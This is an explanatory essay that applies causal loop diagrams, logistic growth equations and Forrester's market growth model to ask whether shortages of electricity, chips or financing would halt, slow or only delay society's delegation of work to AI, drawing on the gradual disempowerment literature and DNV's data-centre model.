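# Electricity, chip and financing constraints as limits on delegation to AI

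## What is being delegated to AI, and what could limit it?

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, whether or not a person still signs off on it. A hospital delegates when it lets AI write its discharge letters, and so does a lender whose loan officers approve whatever an AI model recommends. AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and the electricity, the chips and the money to pay for both can all run short.

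A physical shortage, such as a year in which no new data centre could connect to the grid, might limit how far people can go in handing decisions to AI. It might instead only delay the handover, which would give people more time but leave them delegating the same decisions in the end.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

A single delegated task rarely matters much, but the combined effect of many is a worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known statement of this worry, describes humans slowly losing influence without a hostile machine or any single terrible decision. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover.

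Delegation to AI begins with competition. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that does not, so the second firm follows. States face the same pressure from rival states. So far this is ordinary automation. But institutions serve people partly because they need them: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI fills those roles, an institution can neglect people with little harm to itself, and people lose much of the leverage they might have used to resist further replacement.

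According to this argument, delegation reinforces itself. As institutions delegate more to AI, they need people less and respond to them less, which leaves people with little power to stop further delegation. Kulveit and colleagues also link the economy, culture and the state, arguing that when people lose influence in one, they find it harder to keep it in the others. For instance, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to wage earners who want those companies regulated.

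Delegation differs from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if they lose their influence over consequential decisions and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence alone does not qualify. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between an individual worker's abilities, their dependence on AI, and how much work they actually hand over to it. A shortage of computing power directly limits how much work they can hand over, but may leave their dependence unchanged. For example, an accountant who has forgotten how to reconcile a ledger by hand still depends on AI when the service is at capacity.

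### How to read a causal loop diagram

Circles of this kind are central to system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s to study how organisations and economies change over time. In a causal loop diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction.

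*The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002) uses the example of America Online (AOL), an internet provider that responded to flat-rate rivals by mass-distributing sign-up CDs. In a simplified diagram, more subscribers bring in more revenue, which pays for more promotion, which brings in more subscribers. Every arrow is marked plus. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change anywhere produces more of the same change. But subscribers also load the dial-up lines (plus), load reduces the chance of getting online (minus), and a good chance of getting online keeps subscribers from leaving (plus). This second loop is a balancing loop, in which a rise in subscribers leads to effects that counteract it. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, or none, and balancing if it has an odd number.

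The number of subscribers is a stock, something AOL could count on a given day. Sign-ups and cancellations are flows, which only make sense per week or per month. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) gives the standard equation:

$$\text{Stock}(t) = \text{Stock}(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} [\text{Inflow}(s) - \text{Outflow}(s)]\,ds$$

A service with a million subscribers that gains 50,000 and loses 20,000 in a week (invented figures) ends the week with a stock of 1,030,000. The world's installed AI chips are also a stock, and new data centres add to it. A shortage that stopped this inflow completely would still leave the existing machines running.

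AOL could order more equipment, but delivery and installation took time, and many customers who could not get online left in the meantime.

Many writers call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". The Government of Alberta's *Causal Loop Diagram* guide advises against this because the everyday meaning of "negative feedback" causes confusion. For example, in a widely read scenario from February 2026, Citrini Research imagined AI improving, companies laying off office workers, those workers spending less, and squeezed firms investing still more in AI. It called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", but the loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus signs. Better AI lowers the need for workers, a lower need raises layoffs, layoffs lower spending, and lower spending raises the pressure on margins. Those four links are minus, and the rest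 are plus. The disempowerment circle is also reinforcing because it has two minus signs (delegation lowers the need for people, and responsiveness to people lowers further delegation).

### The limits-to-growth pattern

Reinforcing loops do not run forever. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers, Meadows and Behrens, 1972), a report to the Club of Rome, is the classic treatment of what happens to them. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, attributes exponential growth to reinforcing, or positive feedback, loops, such as interest in a bank account. Its main example is population, where births form a reinforcing loop, since more people have more children, and deaths form a balancing one. Medicine and better living conditions weakened the balancing loop, leaving almost nothing to offset births. Balance could return only through fewer births or more deaths.

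Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) presented this and several similar structures as "archetypes", recurring patterns that managers could learn to recognise. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016) credits Senge with bringing the idea to a wide management audience. In Braun's generic diagram, effort produces results, which encourage more effort. Results also trigger a slowing action that reduces them. A limiting condition, such as the capacity of AOL's lines, determines how strong the slowing action is.

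In this pattern, growth is fast at first, then slows and flattens, and in Braun's version it eventually declines. How smoothly it slows depends mostly on delays. Growth levels off gently if the slowing action responds at once, but if the response is late, growth continues past what the limit can support and then falls back, sometimes repeatedly. Bellinger (2004), in *Limits to Growth*, adds that the balancing loop has little apparent effect for a long time, and that managers who see growth slow usually push harder on whatever worked before, without success. A curve that will flatten in three years can look the same today as one that will not, so rapid AI growth through 2026 is poor evidence that no limit lies ahead.

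Braun sums up the lesson as "something always pushes back". That is too vague to be much use as a claim about the real world, because it doesn't say at what level growth will meet a limit or when. AI could take over nearly every office task before chips ran out, in which case the chip limit would hardly matter. Limits can also change. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, describes environmental limits as layered, linked to one another and changing. Braun and Bellinger both give managers the standard advice to find the limiting condition and remove it. AI companies can do this by spending the proceeds of growth on power plants and chip orders. Whether the limits stop delegation from growing or only delay it depends on how fast they rise compared with demand.

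### From a shortage to a decision

A lack of electricity, chips or credit reaches the person deciding whether to use AI only through several intermediate steps.

Shortages of electricity, chips or financing can limit delegation to AI by restricting computing capacity. A data centre cannot run without a power connection, and one with too few chips stands partly empty. A lack of financing takes effect earlier, because a loan refused today removes capacity that would have opened some years from now. In each case, the world's computing power grows more slowly than demand. Providers can then raise the price of AI work or ration it with usage caps, queues or slower replies, or by reserving the strongest models for the customers who pay most.

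The effect of a computing shortage on delegation depends on whether it limits training, which builds a model, or inference, which runs the model to do work. Unlike a trained employee, a trained model can be copied, and Kulveit and colleagues note that the copies require only computing resources. Every delegated task uses inference, so a shortage of inference capacity restricts delegation now, while a shortage of training capacity holds back better models and restricts what people could delegate later. Many chips can do either job, so a company short of capacity can postpone a training run to keep serving its customers, which would sustain delegation this year but leave next year's models less capable than they would otherwise have been.

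The user, finally, compares costs. In the simplest form, handing over a task saves money when

$$p\,c + s < w\,h$$

where $p$ is the price of a unit of compute, $c$ is the number of units the task needs, $s$ is the cost of checking and correcting the result, $w$ is an hourly wage, and $h$ is the hours a person would take. Take a task worth one hour at $40, with $8 of checking. If the AI uses $2 of compute, the price of compute could rise sixteenfold before the person became cheaper. If a long-running agent uses $30 of compute for the same task, a rise of 7 per cent is enough. Scarcity thus reverses a few decisions with thin margins and leaves a great many cheap ones alone. Rationing is blunter, since a usage cap can stop a task that would have been worth almost any price.

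Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a large trading firm's reply to the Citrini scenario, argues that rapid automation raises demand for compute, which pushes up its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and that firms stop substituting AI for people where this exceeds the marginal cost of human labour. Fortune (2026) quoted that condition and described the mechanism as a natural brake on Citrini's loop. It would limit delegation only for tasks where compute becomes more expensive than human labour, and only for as long as it remains so.

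Two later notes from the same firm suggest different conclusions about compute as a constraint. Citadel Securities' *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) calls compute intensity a limiting factor, because AI agents work in long sequences of steps and so use far more inference than a chatbot answering one question. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) holds that the price to watch is the cost of a useful unit of work (the product $p\,c$ in the inequality above), not the price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill. If compute becomes more expensive but better software needs less of it per task, users may not notice a change. The same note charts forward prices for renting two common Nvidia chips in August 2026, which were somewhat below current prices. This suggests the market expected some easing, though chips lose value as they age anyway.

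This chain forms a balancing loop only when delegation itself causes the shortage. In that case, delegation raises demand for inference, demand raises the price, and the higher price discourages delegation, so the loop has one negative link and is balancing. A drought that cuts hydroelectric output, by contrast, is an external shock that would happen at any level of AI use. A high price also attracts investment, which adds capacity after a delay, brings the price back down and eases the constraint on delegation. How long the constraint lasts depends on how long it takes to build new capacity and on whether some input cannot expand at any price.

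A year without new grid connections would probably not reduce delegation below its present level, because companies could move chips from training to inference, put newer chips into buildings that already have power, and make their software more efficient. But people would hand over fewer decisions to AI that year than they otherwise would have. It is harder to say whether they would catch up afterwards.

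### Physical limits in published accounts of disempowerment

Almost none of the published feedback loops includes this chain of electricity, chip and financing constraints. Kulveit and colleagues' diagram of mutual reinforcement links the economy, culture and states, but has no arrow for any of these constraints. Their text does mention that AI can outbid people for scarce energy. A shortage could therefore slow delegation while also raising household electricity bills, so scarcity would not necessarily favour humans.

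In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh's 2025 account of accumulating AI risks, for using only feedback that reinforces the danger. Jedlička wants to add social limits, such as political mobilisation and people's resistance to feeling pushed. Jedlička also notes one model with a physical limit, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. But that model concerns AI systems improving themselves, not people handing work to them.

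Other accounts also leave out supply. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that delegation weakens human capacity until resistance becomes impossible. The forum essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues overlook society's ability to think clearly, and its only objection to Sahoo is the assumption that this ability starts out healthy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a flowchart that goes from AI capability to widespread use to displaced workers who cannot afford necessities. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) comes closest to including supply. In its "delegation feedback loop", cheaper, faster AI lowers the threshold at which people delegate. The loop has no step at which heavier use makes AI more expensive or slower, although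 by the same logic this would raise the threshold.

The mathematical models have the same gap. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show how skill and reliance can settle into one of two lasting states, depending on where a person starts. They tried variants with several skills, misjudged AI performance and changing AI capability. Price and supply are not among the variants they list. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give an equation for the growth of delegation that simplifies to

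$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,\left[\gamma (K-H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the share of tasks delegated, $K$ is AI capability, $H$ is human capability, $\bar{D}$ is the average delegation of everyone else, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how strongly people respond to better AI and to each other. Delegation speeds up when AI outperforms people and when others delegate. The factor $(1-D)$ slows growth as $D$ approaches 1, but only because few tasks remain to hand over. The equation includes no costs, such as those of electricity, chips or financing.

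In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures force people to practise, and human capability ends up 2.7 times as high. Recurrent outages from a strained grid might have a similar effect, though they simulated failures and not shortages. A steady high price would have a different effect, since people would keep delegating the cheap tasks and practise only the expensive ones. The model's threshold is also somewhat doubtful. In the model, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance, but by their own benchmark average, GPT-4 had passed that point in March 2023.

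## When does a limit stop growth, and when does it only postpone it?

In Park and colleagues' equation, delegation slows only because the tasks run out. The simplest equation in which growth slows because some other resource runs out is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the amount of work AI systems do, $r$ is the rate at which it would grow with unlimited compute, and $K$ is the level at which growth stops. The lecture notes *Single Species Population Modelling* explain the bracket as the unused share of the limit. If the limit is 100 and the population is 7, then 93 per cent of the limit is unused, so the population grows at 93 per cent of its unlimited rate. At 50 it grows at half that rate, and at 100 it does not grow.

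### A limit that stays put

If $K$ is constant and $A_0$ is the starting level, the solution is

$$A(t) = \frac{K A_0}{A_0 + (K-A_0)\,e^{-rt}}$$

As time passes, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and $A$ approaches its ceiling, $K$. Growth per year is largest when $A$ is half of $K$ and falls from then on.

Sunflowers roughly follow a logistic curve. *Logistic Models with Time-Dependent Coefficients and Some of Their Applications* (Lopez, Morin and Suslov, 2010) reanalysed measurements from 1919 in which the plants averaged 18 cm after one week, 36 cm after two and 68 cm after three. Someone who assumed that the height would keep doubling every week would have forecast a plant almost 350 metres tall by the end of the twelfth week. The actual average was 254.5 cm, and the plants had passed half of that around day 34. The fit is not exact, because the growth constant should be the same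 at every measurement but ranges from 0.032 to 0.060.

### A limit that moves

Companies keep building power stations and chip factories, so for AI $K$ usually moves. Suppose it grows steadily at a rate $g$ that is lower than $r$. The easiest way to see what happens is to follow the fraction of the limit in use, $u = A/K$. A fraction grows at the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom, so

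$$\frac{1}{u}\frac{du}{dt} = r(1-u) - g$$

When $u$ is small, the right-hand side is positive and $u$ rises. It stops rising when $r(1-u) = g$, which means

$$u = 1 - \frac{g}{r}$$

From then on $A$ is a constant fraction of $K$, so it grows at the same rate as $K$. The amount of work AI systems do keeps growing indefinitely, but at rate $g$ instead of $r$.

Suppose demand would quadruple every year ($r = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$) while capacity grows 2.5-fold ($g = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$). Use then settles at 34 per cent of the limit and grows 2.5-fold a year. Two thirds of the limit stays unused even during a shortage because the logistic brake comes on gradually, and at 34 per cent it already slows growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold. Lopez and colleagues also solve a version with an extra exponent, which can make the brake come on later and harder. With an exponent of ten, use settles at about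 90 per cent of the limit. Use grows at rate $g$ in both versions, so the growth rate is a more trustworthy result than the share of the limit in use.

If the limit grows faster than $r$, use becomes an ever smaller share of it, and the limit eventually stops slowing growth. The early slowdown still leaves $A$ a constant proportion below its unconstrained path, so $A$ ends up reaching each level later by a fixed amount of time. If the two growth rates are swapped, so that demand would grow 2.5-fold a year and capacity fourfold, and a quarter of the limit is in use at the start, the delay is about five months.

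Growth can continue indefinitely even if the limit on it rises more slowly than exponentially. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) concludes that when the limit rises in a straight line, the growing quantity still increases without bound, however gentle the slope. But for anyone now alive, such a limit can be close to a ceiling. If it rose each year by a fixed amount equal to half its present size, it would take 198 years to reach 100 times that size.

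Limits can also rise in steps. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, modelled a limit that itself rises along an S-curve as new technologies lift it. Growth flattens, picks up again when the limit rises, and flattens a second time. The populations of England and Japan appeared to fit this pattern, with two periods of growth each. A plateau in AI use could therefore be lasting or only a pause before more growth, and the growth curve alone would not show which.

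### Three outcomes

A constraint can have three outcomes. A one-off delay shifts the growth path later by a fixed amount of time. A lasting slowdown lowers the growth rate, so the gap to the unconstrained path keeps widening. A ceiling is a final level that growth cannot pass. In the logistic model with unconstrained growth rate $r$, a limit that grows faster than $r$ gives a one-off delay, one that grows at a steady rate below $r$ gives a lasting slowdown, and one that does not grow gives a ceiling.

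At a growth factor of $m$ a year, reaching $M$ times today's level takes $\ln M / \ln m$ years. The table applies this formula to some invented cases and uses the logistic solution for the ceiling.

| Path | Years to 10 times today's level | Years to 100 times | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: 4x a year | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One-off delay: no growth for a year, then 4x a year | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
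| Lasting slowdown: 2.5x a year | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Ceiling at 50 times today's level | 1.8 | never | never |

At ten times today's level, the path with a ceiling is less than two months behind the unconstrained one, and the one-year stop looks like the worst constraint. By 10,000 times, the one-year stop is the mildest, so ranking the constraints by their effect over the first two years would give the wrong order.

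A sudden loss of capacity usually causes a one-off delay. If capacity doubles every nine months and a disaster destroys half of it, regrowing the lost half takes nine months. A 90 per cent loss takes 3.3 doublings to regrow, or two and a half years. These figures assume that capacity grows in proportion to existing capacity. Losing data centres matters much less if the chip factories survive and go on delivering as many chips as they would have anyway. In that case, 18 months after losing half its capacity, the stock would be 3.5 times its size before the disaster instead of 4 times, and the delay would have shrunk to less than two months.

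Delegation to AI can keep growing under a fixed limit on compute if each task needs less compute over time. If compute froze at today's level but the compute needed per task halved every year, AI systems could do 100 times as much work after 6.6 years. When compute and efficiency both grow, their yearly growth factors multiply. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency doubled, the amount of work AI systems could do would grow fivefold a year and reach 100 times today's level in 2.9 years, sooner than in the table's unconstrained case.

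### When new capacity arrives late

So far we have treated the growth of $K$ as independent of demand. In reality, companies decide how much capacity to build based on demand, and they get that capacity later.

Suppose demand has been quadrupling every year and a data centre takes two years to build. A builder who expects the trend to continue will order enough capacity for sixteen times today's demand. If demand instead grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach only 6.25 times today's level, and 61 per cent of the capacity will stand idle on completion. With a building time of six months, the same mistake would leave 21 per cent idle. If the builder planned for 2.5-fold growth and demand kept quadrupling, the builder could serve only 39 per cent of demand after two years.

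Growing demand fills the idle capacity in about a year. If nobody orders more until then, new capacity arrives two years later, and demand exceeds supply in the meantime. Waiting customers often order more than they need, or order from several suppliers at once, so the next round of building may overshoot too. The result is a cycle of shortage, over-ordering and glut around a trend that still rises.

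*Getting Big Too Fast* simulates a market in which two firms become more competitive as they grow. When demand changed slowly compared with the time needed to adjust capacity, the firms settled where standard economic theory predicts. When demand changed quickly, forecasting errors left them with so much excess capacity that it outweighed the advantage of size.

The speed of AI growth makes ordinary construction times more destabilising. Without a lag, a faster-growing logistic system returns to its limit sooner after a disturbance. With a lag, according to *Consistent role of weak and strong interactions in high- and low-diversity trophic food webs*, faster growth increases stability up to a point and then reduces it. In the simplest version, the limit slows growth according to how much of it was in use $\tau$ years earlier, and oscillations no longer die out once $r\tau$ exceeds $\pi/2$,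 or about 1.57, where $r$ is the continuous annual growth rate far below the limit. A lag of 14 months is enough for something that would otherwise quadruple every year, while something growing 20 per cent a year would need a lag of more than eight years. Real power and chip markets are more complicated than this equation. Bezemer and Akkermans, in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Delays*, used the 2001 peak in chip demand as a test signal and distinguished operational, tactical and strategic delays in the supply chain's response, so even for chips a single figure for the lag is a simplification.

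A cycle of shortage and glut does not by itself change the long-run growth rate. A shortage slows delegation, and the cheap compute of the following glut speeds it up again. But the two effects may not cancel out. A company that dismisses its translators when compute is cheap may not rehire them when it becomes expensive, especially if they have found other work. In that case, each glut would raise delegation by more than the following shortage lowered it.

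### Forrester's model of market growth

A shortage can also discourage the investment that would have ended it. Jay Forrester's article *Market Growth as Influenced by Capital Investment* (1968) contains the classic model of this. According to O'Reilly's *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, the model grew out of Forrester's experience advising young technology firms around Boston. Some such firms grow for a while and then stagnate, and very few grow rapidly for long. The firm in the model sells to an unlimited market, so if it stops growing, its own policies are the cause.

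Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, gives the equations. Customers' orders depend on the sales staff and on how long a delivery takes:

$$\text{Orders} = \text{salespeople} \times \text{contacts per person} \times f(\text{delivery delay})$$

$$\text{Delivery delay} = \frac{\text{backlog}}{\text{delivery rate}}$$

The function $f$ falls as the delay grows. In the first loop, which is reinforcing, sales bring in revenue, which pays for more salespeople, who bring in more sales. In the second, which is balancing, more orders lengthen the backlog and the delay, which puts customers off. In the third, also balancing, managers order more production capacity when the delay exceeds their goal, and the capacity shortens the delay when it arrives later.

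Customers in this model react to the delivery delay, not to the factory's capacity. O'Reilly's *Policy Structure and Formulations for Limits to Sales Growth* rejects the simpler formula, which sets orders equal to the smaller of demand and capacity, because it implies that customers know how much the factory can make. AI users likewise notice a usage cap or a slow reply but don't know whether a substation is late. Managers are not fully informed either. Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid, in *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, quote Forrester's remark that the state of the delivery delay ordinarily "does not immediately reach the attention of decision makers".

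Morecroft tested the firm's sales and capacity policies separately before combining them, and each worked well alone. With unlimited supply, orders and sales staff grew exponentially throughout the 80-month simulation. To test the capacity policy, Morecroft then removed the sales loop and raised orders by half in month 10. The factory at first ran its existing equipment harder, and it added capacity gradually. By month 24, it was filling orders as fast as they came in.

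In the combined run, Morecroft made two changes to the capacity policy. The delivery goal became simply an average of past performance, and managers now waited to expand until the delivery delay was well above the goal. The run began with a delay of four months, twice the initial goal. The firm grew for 18 months, then faltered, and eventually its capacity and sales staff both shrank.

Long delays had cut orders, and with less revenue, the company could afford fewer salespeople. The drifting goal made the problem worse. Managers in this version divide the actual delay by the goal, subtract 0.3 for caution, and leave capacity unchanged if the result is 1. Once the goal has risen to match the actual delay, the ratio is 1 and the result is 0.7, so they cut capacity even though deliveries are still slow.

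Morecroft describes the conditions of this run as extreme. A later study, Schaffernicht's *Three Generic Policies for Sustained Market Growth Based on Two Interdependent Organizational Resources* (2021), simulated firms that expanded their sales staff first, their capacity first, or both together. All three policies could sustain exponential growth if managers chose the settings carefully. Building capacity first produced by far the fastest growth, but it requires heavy spending before the demand exists. The simulations use no data from real firms, but they show that the decline depends on the managers' particular rules and is not built into the three loops.

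### Growth and underinvestment

Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* includes a general version of Forrester's model, called "growth and underinvestment". It adds a second balancing loop to the limits-to-growth pattern, through which managers can invest to raise the limit. But the two balancing loops work at different speeds. Poor service drives customers away within months, while new capacity may take years. When the customers leave, service improves for those who remain, and managers no longer see a need to invest.

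A fall in demand can lead to further falls. Lower demand shortens delays, which weakens the case for investment, so less capacity is added. Service then worsens, and longer delays reduce demand again. This path runs through both balancing loops in a figure of eight, and it is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus signs. The two minus links are that more capacity shortens delays and that longer delays reduce demand.

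According to Kim (2000), in *Systems Archetypes III*, a firm is likely to fall into the spiral if customers leave before it can add capacity, and is fairly safe if it can add capacity first. It can escape by building faster or by finding a warning that comes before customers complain. The longer the firm takes to build, the earlier the warning has to come. A computer company that can quickly hire support staff can wait for calls to rise, but one that needs a year to train them has to watch how many machines it has sold, or even its own marketing plans.

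Kim adds that a firm can pass this test at first and fail it later. If managers gradually accept a longer backlog as normal, they start building later, and customers may begin to leave before the capacity arrives. A firm may also never reach the backlog that would prompt it to expand. The Systems Thinker's *Using "Growth and Underinvestment" for Capital Planning* describes companies that invest once the backlog reaches, say, three months. If customers start leaving at two months, the backlog may seldom reach three.

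A temporary limit therefore becomes permanent when users give up before new capacity arrives and do not come back when it does, and builders base their plans on current demand. The last condition is necessary because builders who relied on a forecast would keep building, and once the capacity existed, low prices might win users back. Kim thinks America Online's experience in the late 1990s resembled the milder case, in which sales recover once the company fixes the shortage.

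A limit that has become permanent in this way is hard to recognise because no one is queuing for capacity. Demand has shrunk to fit what is available, so an observer could easily conclude that people never wanted more.

Forrester modelled a single firm, which can lose customers to competitors, but someone who leaves an overloaded AI provider for a competitor is still delegating to AI. Total delegation falls only if users give the work back to people or never start delegating. Giving work back is difficult for a company that has closed the department or whose staff have lost the skill, so demand from established users will probably outlast a long shortage. Demand from those who have not yet tried delegating a task is more fragile, because they can easily give up after a bad first experience.

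### Four tests for a constraint

Whether a shortage of electricity, chips or money would delay, slow or stop delegation depends mostly on four questions.

1. Does the limit grow with demand? The growth rate of supply matters more than its present size, and so does its response to price. Supply that grows faster when buyers pay more can catch up with demand, while supply that grows at the same pace whatever they pay may hold growth down for decades.

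2. How long is the lag? A lag in years means little until it is set against the growth of demand. During a two-year lag, demand that grows 20 per cent a year rises by less than half, and demand that quadruples every year rises sixteenfold.

3. Can companies use the input more efficiently? Any gain in efficiency counts as extra supply. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and each unit does 1.6 times as much work as the year before, the amount of work can quadruple every year. A constraint that looked like a lasting slowdown would then not slow delegation at all.

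4. Can demand fade before supply arrives? This depends on how long users will put up with the shortage, whether they turn to another AI provider or to people, and whether builders plan from forecasts or from current use. If users turn back to people and builders plan from current use, a shortage that two years of construction would have ended could last indefinitely.

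## What do existing models of AI growth with physical limits show?

The models closest to answering these questions come from energy and climate research. They mainly estimate how much electricity AI will use or how much it will warm the planet, so delegation appears only indirectly, if at all. But each model needs assumptions about whether supply grows with demand and whether users tolerate a shortage, and those assumptions determine most of the results.

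### The scarcer input decides

DNV, a Norwegian company best known for certifying ships and industrial equipment, also publishes forecasts of the world's energy system. In 2025, Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, described a system dynamics model of data centres that takes its electricity prices from DNV's wider energy model. It runs from 1980 to 2060 and separates AI data centres from general-purpose ones, which handle storage, websites and business software. When demand for computing exceeds capacity, companies want more data centres, but they can build only a fraction of the number they want:

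$$\text{Fraction built} = \min\left(\frac{\text{available grid power}}{\text{power required}},\ \frac{\text{available chips}}{\text{chip demand}}\right)$$

Suppose companies want 100 new data centres, but there is only enough grid power for 50 and enough chips for 70 (invented figures). They build 50. If the available power doubles, they build 70, because chips are now the binding constraint. Doubling the power raises construction by only 40 per cent, and any further power would go unused until chip makers produced more. A shortage of one input also has no effect on construction while another input is scarcer. For example, while there is power for only 50 data centres, a factory fire that cut the chip supply from enough for 70 to enough for 55 would not change the number built.

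Real companies have more flexibility than this, since a company short of power can buy more efficient chips. Elsewhere in the model, operators switch to newer chips when energy costs rise relative to the price of computing, which reduces the power each data centre needs.

The formula has no ratio for money. The cost of chips, buildings and power supply affects the price of computing, and thin profit margins leave companies less to reinvest, but companies can always get loans. A third ratio, of funds available to funds required, would be a natural addition. In a credit crisis it would be the smallest of the three, and extra power and chips would then make no difference. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) does treat finance as a limit, though its subject is AI systems that improve themselves. In its equations, AI companies reinvest profits and borrow at a cost, up to a cap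 on debt relative to their own capital, and computing cannot outgrow the power supply.

### What a shortage does in the DNV model

Özgün and colleagues identify nine feedback loops, five reinforcing and four balancing.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | Reinforcing | Data centres strain the grid, which prompts investment, and more data centres can connect later |
| Pressure build-up | Reinforcing | The more data centres companies want, the smaller the fraction they can build, so unmet demand grows and they want still more |
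| Chip production | Reinforcing | Chip orders raise output, experience lowers costs, and cheaper computing attracts more demand |
| Moore's law | Reinforcing | Smaller transistors make computing more profitable, and the resulting chip orders lead to smaller transistors |
| Quality degradation | Reinforcing | Oversupply cuts margins and service worsens, so customers pay less and competition intensifies |
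| Capacity adjustment | Balancing | New data centres close the gap between demand and supply, so companies want fewer |
| Efficiency gains | Balancing | High energy costs push operators towards efficient chips, which lower energy costs |
| Economies of scale | Balancing | High capital costs push operators towards larger data centres, which cost less per unit of computing |
| Price moderation | Balancing | Low prices enlarge the market, competition eases, and prices recover |

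None of the four balancing loops starts from a shortage of grid power or chips, so a shortage does not reduce demand the way it would in the limits-to-growth pattern. Instead, it caps construction directly. The shortage even increases the pressure to expand, because unmet demand grows and strain on the grid attracts investment.

Users in this model are therefore much more patient than the customers in Forrester's, who left when deliveries were slow. A shortage discourages them only through prices, which rise gradually when competition between suppliers eases. So a grid shortage can delay or slow AI, but it can hardly start the spiral in which demand fades and builders lose interest. Özgün and colleagues do not test whether real AI users would wait.

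### Runs with less grid power

In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 GW a year for data centres, and this limit never binds. Data centres' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, and more efficient chips keep it from rising further. AI overtakes general-purpose computing in the 2030s according to the paper's abstract, but in its results AI's power capacity doesn't exceed that of general-purpose computing until the 2040s.

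Quadrupling in 35 years means growth of about 4 per cent a year. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' actual electricity demand grew by 17 per cent in 2025, a rate at which it would quadruple in nine years. Özgün and colleagues also quote a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which data centres' power use worldwide rises from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, or nearly 16 GW a year. A worldwide limit of 15 GW a year would already have constrained growth at that pace. The base run therefore shows that the grid can keep up with growth slower than AI has had so far.

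A grid that adds a fixed amount of capacity each year also sets a limit that rises linearly. If it starts at 100 GW and adds 15 GW a year, it grows by 15 per cent in the first year but only 6 per cent in the eleventh. DNV (2026) similarly now expects exponential growth in data centres' power demand to give way to a more linear but still steep rise, partly because shortages of compute and energy slow the uptake of AI. DNV's *Policy reversals in the US will only have a marginal impact* projects that AI will use 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2040. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports a DNV estimate that all data centres will use 11 per cent in 2060, with AI accounting for about four fifths of that.

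Özgün and colleagues then cut grid availability to 50 and 25 per cent of the base run. From the 2030s, AI's power capacity and energy demand fall below their base-run levels. General-purpose data centres are unaffected, although Özgün and colleagues also write, inconsistently, that competition for the grid constrains them. They attribute the difference to AI's greater need for power. The minimum rule may also contribute, because it applies only to new data centres. General-purpose capacity levels off in the base run, so that sector has little growth to lose, while a sector expanding severalfold depends almost entirely on new connections.

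Slower chip progress has a broader effect than a weak grid. Halving the performance of new chips in the simulation drastically lowers energy demand in both sectors. General-purpose computing suffers for the rest of the run, and AI recovers only moderately. Doubling the performance hardly raises energy demand. A forecaster who looked only at electricity use could easily misread the run with halved performance, because a stagnating chip industry and a very efficient one can both keep electricity use low.

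Some scenarios start from much tighter limits. Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* (2025), from a company that sells electrical equipment, puts electricity demand in 2030 at 127 TWh (terawatt-hours, or billions of kilowatt-hours) if permits, transformers and grid connections hold AI back, and at 504 TWh if nothing does. The fourfold gap illustrates how much bottlenecks could matter, but it is poor evidence that they will be severe, because the lower scenario assumes they are.

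### A loop diagram of AI's limits

*Limits to AI Growth* (January 2025) applies the limits-to-growth pattern to AI using causal loop diagrams, without simulation. Its main diagram has six reinforcing loops. Larger models perform better, which attracts capital, which pays for larger models. Competition and hype attract more capital, and growth in models and growth in hardware encourage each other. The diagram also has one balancing loop, in which scaling laws (the observed relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute) limit how far companies can keep scaling.

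The paper names performance, training data and energy as the limits the industry is trying to overcome. In its diagram, no arrow leads from environmental damage or social harm back to growth because, according to the paper, nobody holds companies to account for them. If residents began blocking data centres on a large scale, the diagram would need such an arrow.

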